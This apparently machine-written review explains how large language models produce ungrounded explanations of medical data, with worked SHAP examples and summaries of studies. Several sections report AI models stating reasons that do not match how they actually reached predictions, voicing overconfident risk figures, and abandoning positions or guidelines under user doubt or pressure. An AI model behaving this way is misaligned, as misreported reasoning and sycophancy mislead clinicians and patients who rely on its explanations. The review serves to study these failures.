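# Ungrounded explanations of medical data by large language models

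## What it means for an explanation to agree with medical data

Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. People now ask them to explain medical numbers in ordinary language. The input may be a few rows from an electronic health record (a hospital's stored tables and free-text notes on a patient), the output of a risk score, or the results table of a clinical trial. The model returns a paragraph or two that usually reads well, but parts of it may contradict the numbers or have no support in them. Such statements are *ungrounded*, and they matter because a doctor or patient who reads the explanation instead of the table will act on it.

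### Three things a sentence can agree with

Judging whether an explanation agrees with "the data" requires choosing what to compare it with: the source data, the computation, or general medical knowledge. The *source data* are what the explanation is meant to describe, such as a patient's laboratory values, a regression table, or a record. A statement is *grounded* if it follows from them. The *computation* is the procedure that turned a patient's values into a prediction, such as a regression equation or a few hundred decision trees. Facts about the computation include which inputs it used and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. *General medical knowledge* is the information in textbooks and guidelines about patients in general.

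Suppose a risk model for heart attack does not use smoking as an input, and a language model explains one of its predictions with the sentence "Smoking has raised this patient's risk." If the patient smokes, the sentence agrees with the patient's record and with medical knowledge. It is still false as an explanation of the prediction, because the risk model would have given the same number to a non-smoker with the same other values. If the patient has never smoked, the sentence also contradicts the record, although smoking does raise the risk of heart attack.

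A statement about a statistical result can also be true without following from that result. In an invented trial, the hazard ratio for death (roughly, the death rate on the drug divided by the rate on placebo) is 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.78 to 1.09. Larger trials may have shown that the drug reduces deaths, but that conclusion does not follow from this trial, because the interval includes values both below and above 1.

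In the best-known medical case, a pneumonia risk model learned to give patients with asthma a lower risk of complications. Caruana and colleagues reported this in 2015, and Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount it in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*. Doctors treat such patients aggressively, and the model did not account for the treatment. The explanation "asthma raised the predicted risk" would be consistent with medical knowledge but wrong about both the dataset and the model, and it would hide the defect that an explanation should reveal.

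Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, scored these kinds of agreement separately. Their prediction model, built from decision trees, estimated the risk of death in intensive care. A small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, then explained the predictions in two ways: from a single prompt, and through a four-step pipeline that included a step for clinical guidelines. On the 14 patients available for comparison, the pipeline raised the guideline score from 0.14 to 0.76, while the explanations' overlap with the three features that counted most in the prediction fell from 0.17 to 0.08. With only 14 patients and overlapping confidence intervals for the last two scores, that fall may be due to chance. Both overlap scores were probably low because the language model received the patient's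 data and the predicted probability but not the features that drove the prediction, so it had to guess them, presumably from medical knowledge.

### Feature contributions and an invented patient

To check a text against the computation, we need a description of the computation short enough to compare with a paragraph. For predictions from tables, this is usually a list of *feature contributions*. A feature is one column of the table, such as age or serum creatinine, and its contribution is how much it raised or lowered one prediction relative to the average prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the most common method for calculating these contributions.

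Here is an invented model that predicts acute kidney injury in hospital patients. Its output is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds (the risk divided by one minus the risk). Its baseline, the average output before accounting for any of the patient's values, is −1.50.

| Feature | Patient's value | Contribution (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Serum creatinine | 2.1 mg/dL | +0.90 |
| Age | 71 years | +0.40 |
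| Systolic blood pressure | 118 mmHg | −0.30 |
| Statin use | yes | −0.20 |

The total is −1.50 + 0.90 + 0.40 − 0.30 − 0.20 = −0.70. A log-odds value x corresponds to a risk of 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so the baseline is 18% and this patient's prediction is 33%. Creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, made the largest contribution. Its 0.90 multiplies the odds by e^0.90, about 2.5, whatever they were before, so it can't be read as 90 percentage points or any other fixed number of points. SHAP can also run on the probability scale, so a text has to use the same scale as its table. Padmanabhan and colleagues give the example of a patient at 15% against an average of 10%, where age adds 2 percentage points, blood pressure adds 4 and medication subtracts 1.

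Blood pressure has a minus sign here, even though high blood pressure is bad for kidneys, because contributions measure departures from a typical patient. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) makes this point about blood pressure in particular. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent features, a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average. If the average systolic pressure were 130 and each mmHg added 0.025 to the log-odds, this patient's 118 would contribute 0.025 × (118 − 130) = −0.30. This patient's pressure therefore lowers the risk even though higher pressure raises it in this model, and a careless writer can easily confuse the two statements.

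In a model that is not linear, a feature's contribution depends on which other features are already in play. Imagine bringing in the patient's values one at a time and noting how far the expected prediction moves at each step. Suppose creatinine moves it by 0.80 when it comes before age and by 1.00 when it comes after, because the model treats high creatinine as more alarming in old people. Age moves it by 0.30 when it comes first and by 0.50 when it comes second. Either order gives 1.30 in total. SHAP takes the averages, 0.90 for creatinine and 0.40 for age. With four features there are 24 orders to average over, and in general the contribution of feature *i* is

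$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all features, *S* is a set of features already in play, and *v*(*S*) is the expected prediction given those features. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. Lundberg and Lee proved that only these values meet three conditions at once: the contributions add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature whose effect grows from one model to another never loses contribution.

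The proof settles the contributions only once *v* is chosen, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that this choice has consequences. When creatinine is left out, a program may fill it in from all patients or only from patients who resemble this one, and the two methods can give different tables. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, point out that cutting a numeric column into bands can also change the explanation drastically. If a SHAP table describes the prediction model badly, a text that matches the table perfectly will too. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, checked *narratives*, short prose explanations that a language model writes from feature contributions, against SHAP tables. They state openly that they count agreement with the table as agreement with the model only if the table is right.

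### The same patient in prose

Now suppose a language model receives the kidney table and returns this:

> At 71, age is the main reason for the raised risk. A creatinine of 1.2 adds to it, as does his blood pressure.

A busy reader would notice nothing wrong with this explanation, because the age is right, the risk is above baseline, and creatinine does add to it. But the explanation gives the creatinine as 1.2 when it was 2.1. This *value error* is serious because 1.2 is close to the upper end of normal for a man and 2.1 is well above it. The last clause contains a *sign error*, since blood pressure lowered the prediction by 0.30. The opening sentence contains a *rank error* because it calls age the main reason, when creatinine contributed more than twice as much. A program can score all three kinds of error against the table, as Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues did.

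The word "his" is a different kind of problem. The table has no row for sex. If the rest of the prompt didn't mention it either, the language model supplied it, and "his" is an *unsupported addition*, a claim that the source data neither confirm nor contradict. Additions are often longer than this and look more useful. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues asked for them by prompting the language model to suggest why each feature might have contributed as it did. They called these suggestions assumptions and kept them separate from faithfulness, because they can't be checked against a SHAP table. For this patient, "Older kidneys have less reserve" would be one. It is medically reasonable, but the reader cannot see that it came from outside the table.

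An explanation contains an *invented cause* when it presents a contribution as a causal mechanism. For example, "The statin is protecting his kidneys" presents a contribution of −0.20 as a treatment effect, but the table shows only that the model gives statin users a lower prediction. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, illustrates the difference using simulated subscription data with known causes. Customers who reported more software bugs got higher predictions of renewal, although reporting a bug had no effect on renewal and encountering one had a negative effect. Customers who needed the product used it more, reported more bugs and also renewed. Statin users may likewise differ from other patients in some way that explains their lower predictions. A language model can also name a cause that the prediction model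 never used. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, by Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), GPT-4o mini explained predictions that school students would fail. It told some students that their very bad health could "significantly affect your ability to focus", although it had been told in its prompt that the prediction model had not used health.

*Overstated certainty* is easier to spot when a text turns a 33% risk into "he will develop kidney injury" than when it comes from ignoring missing measurements. Lactate was missing from 81.5% of rows in the intensive care data that Zhu and colleagues used, and they warn that a text that doesn't mention such gaps may sound more certain than the evidence allows. Asking the language model for a confidence figure does not necessarily help. In *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026) had a small model,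 Qwen 2.5 7B, predict acute kidney injury from real hospital admissions. Its average stated confidence was 0.86 under a prompt where it was right 49% of the time, and 0.94 under one where it was right 75% of the time. If its confidence had been *calibrated*, those averages would have been 0.49 and 0.75.

An explanation can mislead even if every statement in it is true. "A creatinine of 2.1 and an age of 71 both raise the risk" is accurate, but those two features alone would have taken the prediction to −0.20, a risk of 45%. The reader isn't told that blood pressure and statin use brought the risk back down to 33%. Every short text leaves something out, and nobody wants a sentence for each of fifty columns. But it is a *misleading omission* if the missing part would change the reader's view of how large the risk is or what contributes to it. Sometimes the omission happens before the language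 model starts writing. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), an audit of credit-risk explanations, found that the prompt included only four features, which carried on average 72% of the total attribution for a case.

### Why a convincing text proves little

An explanation is *faithful* to the source data, or to the way a model reached its prediction, if it reports that correctly. It is *plausible* if it convinces a reader. *LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025) scored the two separately for medical questions. When the language model Gemma 7B explained whether kidneys from elderly donors suit young recipients, its answer scored 0.87 for plausibility and 0.47 for faithfulness. LExT measures plausibility largely by similarity to an expert's explanation, without using readers, and its faithfulness score concerns the language model's own reasoning, not the source data. The scores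 suggest that an answer can closely resemble an expert's and still be a poor account of how the model reached it.

Van den Bulck and colleagues use the term *plausible falsehood* for a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the SHAP values. In one of their non-medical tables, one to five years of work experience counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a drawback on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability. In another example, the three most important features all pointed towards a student passing, so they could not explain the unfavourable prediction, and two other language models made up a reason. Students who had never failed a class were told that they had "faced challenges in the past". A language model would face the same difficulty in explaining a hospital alert whose main features all look reassuring.

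Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues produced such conflicts on purpose. They reversed the signs in SHAP tables about football, credit and school results, so that scoring goals, for example, seemed to hurt a team's chances of an award. They then asked four leading language models of 2024 to report the reversed tables. In 15% to 31% of cases, depending on the model, the narrative gave the original, sensible sign instead. This tendency to give the expected answer looks almost harmless here, because the general knowledge was right and the tables were nonsense. It would be wrong with the asthma model, because doctors most need to be able to trust an explanation when the table is surprising.

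Writing this prose requires no calculation. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes language modelling as predicting how probable a word is given the words around it. After "71-year-old" and "raised risk of kidney injury", the phrase "age is a major factor" is likely whether the contribution was +0.40 or −0.40, and it will be correct for many patients. A reader cannot tell from the sentence alone whether it depended on the table, but changing the sign in the table and asking again can at least give a hint.

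Asking the language model how it reached its answer does not settle much either. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model of early 2026, twenty artificial tables with two columns each, and asked it to classify new points and state the rule it had used. On four of the tables, the classifications were largely right, but the stated rule would have divided the points differently.

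## Asking a language model to predict from a patient table and explain itself

The quickest way to get a prediction with reasons is to paste the patient's row into a prompt and ask a language model for both. Without a separate prediction model, there is no list of feature contributions to check the explanation against. Anyone judging the result needs to know whether the prediction is accurate and whether the stated reasons influenced it.

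### How well a language model predicts from rows of numbers

Garnelo and Czarnecki sent Claude Opus 4.6 a single message with the labelled rows of a dataset, some unlabelled rows, and an instruction to predict a class for each. They allowed no tools, no code and no second turn. They started from 17 small public datasets, several of them medical, and two artificial ones, and kept 11 after checks for memorised data and for datasets that no method could learn. Eight conventional methods, such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours, worked from the same rows. To average over datasets, they rescaled accuracy:

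$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{acc}-\text{acc}_{\text{maj}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{best}}-\text{acc}_{\text{maj}}}$$

Here acc_maj is the accuracy of always predicting the most common class, and acc_best is the accuracy of the best conventional method. Claude averaged about 0.42, less than halfway from acc_maj to acc_best.

Practitioners have several explanations for this weakness. Garnelo and Czarnecki tested five of them by changing one thing at a time.

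| Suspected cause | What they changed | Effect on Claude's score |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping classes | Moved one class away from the other in five steps, until they no longer overlapped | Rose slightly, to only about 0.4 at full separation, where the conventional methods succeeded |
| A table flattened into text | Added the correct answer as one more column, among up to 60 others | At or near the maximum, because Claude found the column and copied it |
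| Long decimal numbers | Rounded values to 8, 4 or 1 decimal places | None |
| Too many rows to classify at once | Split the test rows into halves and quarters | None (0.42, 0.41 and 0.41) |
| Too many columns | Mixed the original columns into 1, 2, 4, 8 or more new ones | Fell as the number of columns grew |

In the last test, each new column was a random weighted sum of all the original ones, which changes the number of columns while roughly preserving the information in them. As the number of columns increased, the conventional methods stayed level or improved, but Claude got worse. From about 16 columns, it did no better on most datasets than always predicting the most common class. In a cleaner version of the test, Garnelo and Czarnecki expanded artificial data from two columns to as many as 64, each a mixture of the original two. The extra columns added no information, but Claude's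 score still dropped quickly.

They don't know why. When the table has two columns, Claude's predictions look like those of a method that copies the labels of nearby points, and the closest conventional method agreed with them on 91.6% of the positions tested. On the real datasets, none of 252 versions of conventional methods agreed with Claude on more than 64.8% of predictions. So for a wide table, nobody has a simple description of Claude's computation to compare an explanation with.

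These tables differ from a hospital's in two ways that probably matter. Their columns were labelled with numbers, so Claude could not draw on medical knowledge, and the mixing spread the useful information over every column. In a real patient table, a single column such as creatinine may contain much of it. In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.3 Instant 18 named variables for each of 435 intensive care patients with bleeding in the brain, and asked in March 2026 for each patient's probability of dying in hospital. Without any example patients, it gave a patient who died a higher probability than one who survived 87% of the time. XGBoost, a method that builds many decision trees, did so 91% of the time after training on 1,016 earlier patients. A language model can evidently predict well from 18 columns when their names are meaningful.

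### Scores that look better than they are

A language model can also do well because the dataset was in its training data. To test for this, Garnelo and Czarnecki removed every row of one class from the labelled examples and asked Claude to classify those rows. A method that learns only from the examples cannot give a label that is absent from them, so all eight conventional methods scored zero. Claude, however, gave almost every held-out row of the Wisconsin breast cancer dataset its original label. Garnelo and Czarnecki concluded that Claude had memorised this standard dataset, and they dropped the dataset along with three others.

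The probe's result may have an explanation other than memorisation. The instructions in their main experiments mentioned both class 0 and class 1. If the probe used the same wording, Claude could have given the missing label to any rows that looked unlike the examples. But other evidence supports memorisation. In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) report that Bordt and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised whole datasets word for word, and that accuracy fell by 6 percentage points when the values no longer matched what the models had memorised. In a test reported in *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025), GPT-4o recovered the column names of a heart disease dataset and produced realistic rows for it.

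Asking a model to recite rows can miss knowledge of a table that falls short of exact recall. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, hid a fifth of the values in a row and offered five ways to fill the gaps, only one of them correct. Across seven open models, they found clear signs of earlier exposure in four of eight public datasets. The eight included one on diabetes and one on blood donation. A good score on a famous medical dataset is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would do on a hospital's own unpublished records.

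A model can also score highly without having memorized the data. Gorla and Puduppully re-examined Tabula-8B, a version of Llama 3 8B trained further on tables. Its accuracy on a stroke dataset was 94.9%, the same as giving every patient the most common answer. It did no better than this baseline on 65 of 165 datasets. If such a model gave reasons for individual patients, it would be explaining a prediction that it makes for nearly all of them.

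A model can also rank patients well by risk but give inaccurate risk figures. In the study by Kuo and colleagues, 86 of the 435 patients (20%) died. The sensitivity and specificity they report for GPT-5.3 without examples imply that it gave about 237 patients a risk of 50% or more, and that 83 of them (35%) died. If the figures were calibrated, at least half should have died. Kuo and colleagues ran no formal calibration analysis and warn against treating their results as direct evidence of miscalibration, but these counts are hard to explain any other way.

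The cut-offs also suggest that GPT-5.3 overstated the risk of death. Kuo and colleagues looked for the cut-off that best balances sensitivity against specificity. For calibrated risks, this should be near the overall death rate, since patients above that rate are more likely than average to die. The best cut-off was 0.16 for XGBoost but between 0.74 and 0.88 for GPT-5.3, depending on the prompt, so a stated risk of around 80% from GPT-5.3 meant something like an average risk for this group. The prompt also changed the stated risks. When they added example patients, all of whom had died, the share of survivors with a stated risk of at least 50% rose from 44% to 62%.

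When an explanation opens with "this patient has an 80% risk of dying", that figure may therefore be wrong. In *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues had already found that two older models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B, had a limited ability to estimate the probability of a diagnosis from structured records.

### Reasons that move separately from predictions

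Garnelo and Czarnecki tested Claude's explanations on their twenty artificial two-column tables, the setting where it predicts best. For each table, Claude saw 160 labelled points and returned predictions for 40 more, an explanation in words, and its rule as a formula. They ran the formula to see where it divided the points. For six tables, both the predictions and the rule matched the pattern in the data. For four, the predictions largely matched it but the rule did not. For the other ten, neither matched.

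The stated rule thus failed to match the source data in 14 of 20 tables, but that figure doesn't measure whether Claude reported its own method. The four mixed cases are better evidence on that question, because a rule that divides the points wrongly could not have produced largely correct predictions. In the ten failures, the rule and the predictions may have agreed with each other and both been wrong. Garnelo and Czarnecki also made only one call per table and judged the match qualitatively.

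Dasula and colleagues came at the question by changing the prompt and tracking predictions and reasons separately. For each of 300 hospital admissions, about half of them with acute kidney injury, Qwen 2.5 7B (released in 2024) returned a prediction, a confidence figure and a ranked list of five features with the direction of each. They compared this list with the five largest SHAP contributions in an XGBoost model trained on 8,000 other admissions, using an *attribution disagreement score*:

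$$\text{ADS}=1-\tau$$

Kendall's τ compares two rankings pair by pair. Without ties, it is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. The invented kidney patient's table ranks creatinine first, then age, blood pressure and statin use. A text that swaps creatinine and age reverses one of the six pairs, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67 and the score, 1 − τ, is 0.33. Identical rankings score 0 and exactly opposite ones score 2.

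When a feature appears in only one of the two lists of five, Dasula and colleagues give it rank 6 in the other. With the usual correction for ties, two lists with no features in common then score about 1.7. A high score may therefore mean that Qwen named different features rather than the same ones in reverse order.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Disagreement score | Same top feature | Same direction, for shared features | Average stated confidence |
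|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's data only | 49.0% | 1.54 | 2% | 60% | 0.86 |
| Data and XGBoost's top five SHAP features | 52.0% | 0.88 | 38% | 99.9% | 0.86 |
| Data and four solved examples | 68.3% | 1.40 | 1% | 44% | 0.94 |
| Data, SHAP features and examples | 75.3% | 0.38 | 82% | 100% | 0.94 |

With the patient's data alone, Qwen did not correctly identify a single case of kidney injury. When it was also given the SHAP features, its explanations repeated the direction given for each feature almost perfectly, but its accuracy rose by only 3 points, or nine patients. Dasula and colleagues call this *shallow adoption*. A reader would have seen the right features with the right signs, although the predictions were still close to chance.

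The solved examples did the reverse, raising accuracy by 19 points while hardly changing which features Qwen named. If the stated reasons had been producing the predictions, it would be odd for the two to improve separately.

Qwen did best with both additions, though part of that gain may be leakage. The SHAP features largely reveal XGBoost's prediction, since a list with mostly plus signs usually means that XGBoost predicted kidney injury. XGBoost was right for 82.3% of these patients and Qwen for 75.3%, so Qwen would still have done better by copying XGBoost's predictions.

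Qwen's confidence was also a poor guide to its errors. It depended on whether the prompt contained examples, and barely differed between right and wrong answers. Among the 105 patients for whom XGBoost was most confident, XGBoost was right 99% of the time. Qwen with examples was right for 65% of them, at an average confidence of 0.94. Qwen's accuracy was lowest, at 54%, on the 35 patients for whom XGBoost was least confident. This does not fully fit the *inverse difficulty effect* that Dasula and colleagues describe, in which Qwen fails most where XGBoost is most confident.

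They then built a *calibrator*, a second program that estimates how likely Qwen is to be right about a particular patient. Its inputs are the disagreement score, other measures of overlap between the two lists, and both models' confidence. For Qwen with examples, the calibrator reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.254 to 0.080. It correctly predicted whether Qwen would be right for 77% of patients, compared with 68% for assuming that Qwen is always right.

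This improves on Qwen's own figures, but it needs an XGBoost model that already predicts better than Qwen. Qwen was right and XGBoost wrong for only nine of the 300 patients, and choosing between the two models by their confidence did not beat XGBoost alone. The calibrator might help someone decide when to distrust Qwen's explanation, but it gives little reason to use Qwen's predictions.

### Reasons that follow the names of the columns

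The disagreement score can't show whether Qwen reported its own reasons correctly, because Qwen might have used different features from XGBoost. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, avoided this problem by calculating SHAP values for the language models themselves. They asked a model for the same prediction hundreds of times, each time replacing different features with typical values, and recorded how its answer changed. They tested four open models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on three financial tables.

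For each numeric feature, the researchers worked out whether higher values raised the model's prediction, lowered it or did neither. They then asked the same model whether the feature would have a positive, negative or neutral effect. Random guessing would match a third of the time. When the models also had to give a reason, the best one, Gemma 2 9B, matched its own behaviour on 57% of features on average, and Qwen 2.5 7B matched on 29%. For companies at risk of bankruptcy, both Qwen and Mistral 7B labelled their most influential feature as having a positive effect, although higher values of it lowered their predictions.

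AlMarri and colleagues suggest that these answers came from words in the feature names, such as "cash" or "profit", instead of relationships in the dataset. That is plausible, but their question almost guarantees it because it gave the model only the task and the name of one feature, with no rows or values. They recommend replacing the names with neutral codes, which would also test the idea.

Something similar seems to happen with medical variables. Kuo and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 to rank its 18 inputs by importance, and under every prompt it placed the motor score of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard measure of consciousness, among the more important ones. Doctors also consider the motor score important, but it ranked near the bottom in XGBoost. It may have added little to XGBoost's predictions because the eye-opening score and limb strength carry much of the same information. If so,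 the explanation "The low motor score raises this patient's risk" would be medically sound in general but would poorly describe what predicted death in this dataset.

Further training on the dataset might bring a language model's stated reasons closer to a conventional model's SHAP values. VUMC News reports that a Vanderbilt University team further trained GPT-4o to predict which cancer patients would stop their at-home medication too early. With data from 2,364 patients, it performed about as well as conventional models. Its stated reasons agreed with the SHAP values of the best conventional model on the top features, body mass index and age. Among lower-ranked features, GPT-4o gave more weight to earlier illnesses, and the conventional model to drugs and procedures.

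### Changing the input to test a reason

A user without access to SHAP values can still test a stated reason. For example, a language model might predict injury from the kidney patient's row and give the creatinine of 2.1 as its main reason. The user can then change the 2.1 to 1.0, leave everything else the same, and ask again in a new conversation. Creatinine affected the prediction if the predicted risk clearly falls, and probably didn't if the risk stays the same.

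Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six models, using 150 medical exam questions instead of tables. Each model answered a question and cited the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and GPT-4o mini cited both the facial features and the heart defect. Removing the facial features did not change its answer, but removing the heart defect did. Across all questions and models, removing a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time.

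The other 77% may still have influenced the diagnosis. If a patient has two findings that each suffice for the diagnosis, removing only one would change nothing even if the model used both. Some removals are also hard to interpret. Two of the concepts that counted as causal for the newborn, DiGeorge syndrome and low parathyroid function, are diagnoses that GPT-4o mini supplied rather than findings in the printed case.

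Unstable models create the opposite problem, because an answer that changes easily makes every cited reason look important. This may be part of why Bolla and colleagues found that removals changed wrong answers more often than right ones (40% against 21%). OpenBioLLM, the least accurate of the six models, kept its answer in only about half of the rewordings that preserved the clinical content. A fair test on a patient table should therefore run each version several times and include a change that ought to make no difference, such as a new column order, to measure how often the answer changes anyway.

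Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited exam questions and checked whether models changed their written reasoning as well as their answers. The edits included turning "mild" into "severe", reversing a negation and changing the patient's age. Two clinicians reviewed a sample and found that the original answer remained defensible after 98.5% of the edits, so keeping it was often not a mistake, but the reasoning should still have reflected the edit. In eleven open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, 72.9% of the edits changed neither the answer nor the relevant words in the reasoning. For example, when a question about preventing *acute* mountain sickness was changed to ask about *chronic* mountain sickness, Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning still discussed the acute form.

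Tests can compare real patients instead of edited records. *SUP-MIMIC* (2026) pairs intensive care patients who look similar but have different diagnoses, and patients who look different but have the same diagnosis. Some of the 13 models tested did well on single patients but were inconsistent across these pairs, which a doctor reading one explanation at a time could not see.

### When the user expresses doubt

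A user can also question the model's answer without changing the patient's data. Doubt adds no evidence, so reasons based on the data should not change. *Medal Matters* (2024) found that models got more questions about Olympic medals wrong after a user expressed doubt, and introduced the term *doubt robustness* for how well a model's answers hold up.

*A Pilot Study on Doubt Robustness of LLMs in Clinical Prediction Explanation* tests how language models respond to doubt when they explain predictions of death in hospital. The models explained a risk prediction, stated whether they agreed with it, and were then challenged by the user. Models trained to follow instructions often reversed their position. Models trained to reason at length were steadier, but not reliably so. The models' answers also depended heavily on the prediction they had to explain, and less on what actually happened to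 the patient. When a doctor asks "are you sure?", the answer may therefore reflect the model's tendencies more than the patient's condition.

Models vary widely in how often they give in to pressure. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients pressed 19 models to depart from clinical guidelines. The rate at which models gave in ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 3 mini to 100% for Mistral Medium 3.1. Newer models did not consistently give in less often. GPT-5 mini gave in 46.7% of the time, compared with 9.3% for the older GPT-4.1 nano.

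Longer reasoning does not always protect against this either. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that reasoning versions of models were more accurate on medical questions, but that their reasoning could also justify a user's wrong suggestion, especially when the user claimed authority. Asking for more explanation may therefore fail to reveal an error, because the extra text may justify it.

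### The case that explanations do help

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. They studied 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on seven datasets. Three of these were medical, covering heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer. A model first classified a patient and explained its answer. A second language model, the predictor, then guessed how the first would classify a similar patient from the same dataset who differed in at most two features. The predictor guessed once without the explanation and once with it.

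They measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.1% with them. They gained 9.6 points out of a possible 27.5, a *normalized simulatability gain* of 35%. Across the 18 models, this gain ranged from 11% to 37%, and among the datasets it was highest for diabetes, at 43%. On average, these explanations carried information about how the models behave.

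Mayne and colleagues also gave the predictors an explanation by a model from a different family (Claude instead of GPT-5, for example) that had reached the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was then 31.7%, compared with 35.9% for the models' own explanations, and the difference was between 2 and 4 points for every family. Most of the benefit therefore didn't require self-knowledge, because another capable model could provide it by knowing which factors usually matter in heart disease or diabetes. The small remaining difference suggests that models have some access to their own reasons.

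Without explanations, the predictors too often predicted that the answer would change between two similar patients, and the explanations helped partly by correcting this. Stronger predictors made this mistake less often, and explanations raised their accuracy by only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for weaker ones.

Some explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The share ranged from 6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15% for Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model. In the breast cancer dataset, explanations were 1.8 times as likely to mislead all five predictors when only one of the two patients had received radiotherapy.

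These results are more compatible with the critical ones than the papers' titles suggest. Bolla and colleagues tested whether each cited concept was necessary for the answer, while Mayne and colleagues tested whether the explanation as a whole improved a guess about a similar patient. An explanation that cites one factor that affected the answer and four that didn't would do badly on Bolla's test but could still pass Mayne's. AlMarri and colleagues tested general statements about features, not explanations for particular patients, and used smaller and older models. Dasula and colleagues compared Qwen's reasons with those of a different model.

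The positive result is probably the more useful one for someone who wants to understand a language model's behaviour over many patients. A doctor with a single patient is in a worse position, because nothing in a misleading explanation marks it as one of the 6%. Mayne and colleagues themselves warn that an average may not give enough assurance where safety is critical.

### What changes when the model can run code

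A language model that can run code may fit a logistic regression to the rows instead of combining thirty columns as it writes its answer. The decline that Garnelo and Czarnecki measured therefore applies only to models that predict without code. So do the accuracy figures for Qwen in the kidney study and the SHAP results of AlMarri and colleagues, whose prompt forbade coding and calculation. It is less clear whether GPT-5.3 ran code to produce its risk estimates. Kuo and colleagues ruled out extra training and outside retrieval, but they used the ChatGPT website, which did not show them its full settings.

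A language model that uses code can still recognise a famous dataset or back down when a user objects. It can also fit a regression and then give a reason that the regression never used, but a reader can check that reason against the regression's coefficients.

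## Putting a prediction model's feature contributions into words

A hospital can have a conventional model such as XGBoost predict the risk, a program calculate the SHAP contributions, and a language model write only the narrative. The language model then has to copy a few values, state whether each one raised or lowered the predicted risk, and rank them by importance, rather than explain a prediction of its own. Anyone with the table of contributions can check the result. Some language models now do this well, while others state the wrong direction for more than a quarter of the contributions. Even a narrative without errors can mislead a reader about treatment, because a contribution describes how a feature affected the model's prediction, not how it affects the disease.

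### Where errors enter the prompt

For the invented kidney patient, the prompt would say that the model predicts acute kidney injury and explain what a contribution means. It would then list the patient's values, the predicted risk of 33% and the contributions, and end with instructions for writing the text. Any of these parts can cause errors.

The meaning of a plus sign depends on what the model predicts. In the kidney model it means a higher risk, while in *Narrative-based Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Making* (Pan, 2025), a master's thesis on the blood cancer multiple myeloma, it means longer survival. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (2025), Feustel, Rach and colleagues had an OpenAI model (their paper names both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o) answer questions about credit and diabetes predictions. They flipped the SHAP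 charts so that positive bars pointed towards a good result and explained this in the prompt, but the model sometimes went back to the usual reading. Experts rated its answers about SHAP 2.35 out of 5 for factual correctness, compared with 4.55 for fixed templates, though each average comes from only five answers and 20 ratings. When the prompt instead supplied background knowledge as ordinary text, the model's answers did about as well as the templates.

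A language model can mistake the direction of a feature's contribution if the prompt compares the patient's values with those of an unsuitable group. SHAP measures contributions relative to the average prediction, so the natural comparison is with all patients. Van den Bulck and colleagues instead gave averages only for people with a favourable prediction. The kidney patient's systolic pressure of 118 lowered the predicted risk because the overall average was 130. If the prompt gave only the average for patients with a low predicted risk, say 115, a language model could easily conclude that the pressure was rather high and raised the risk. *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns* avoids this by giving statistics for all patients.

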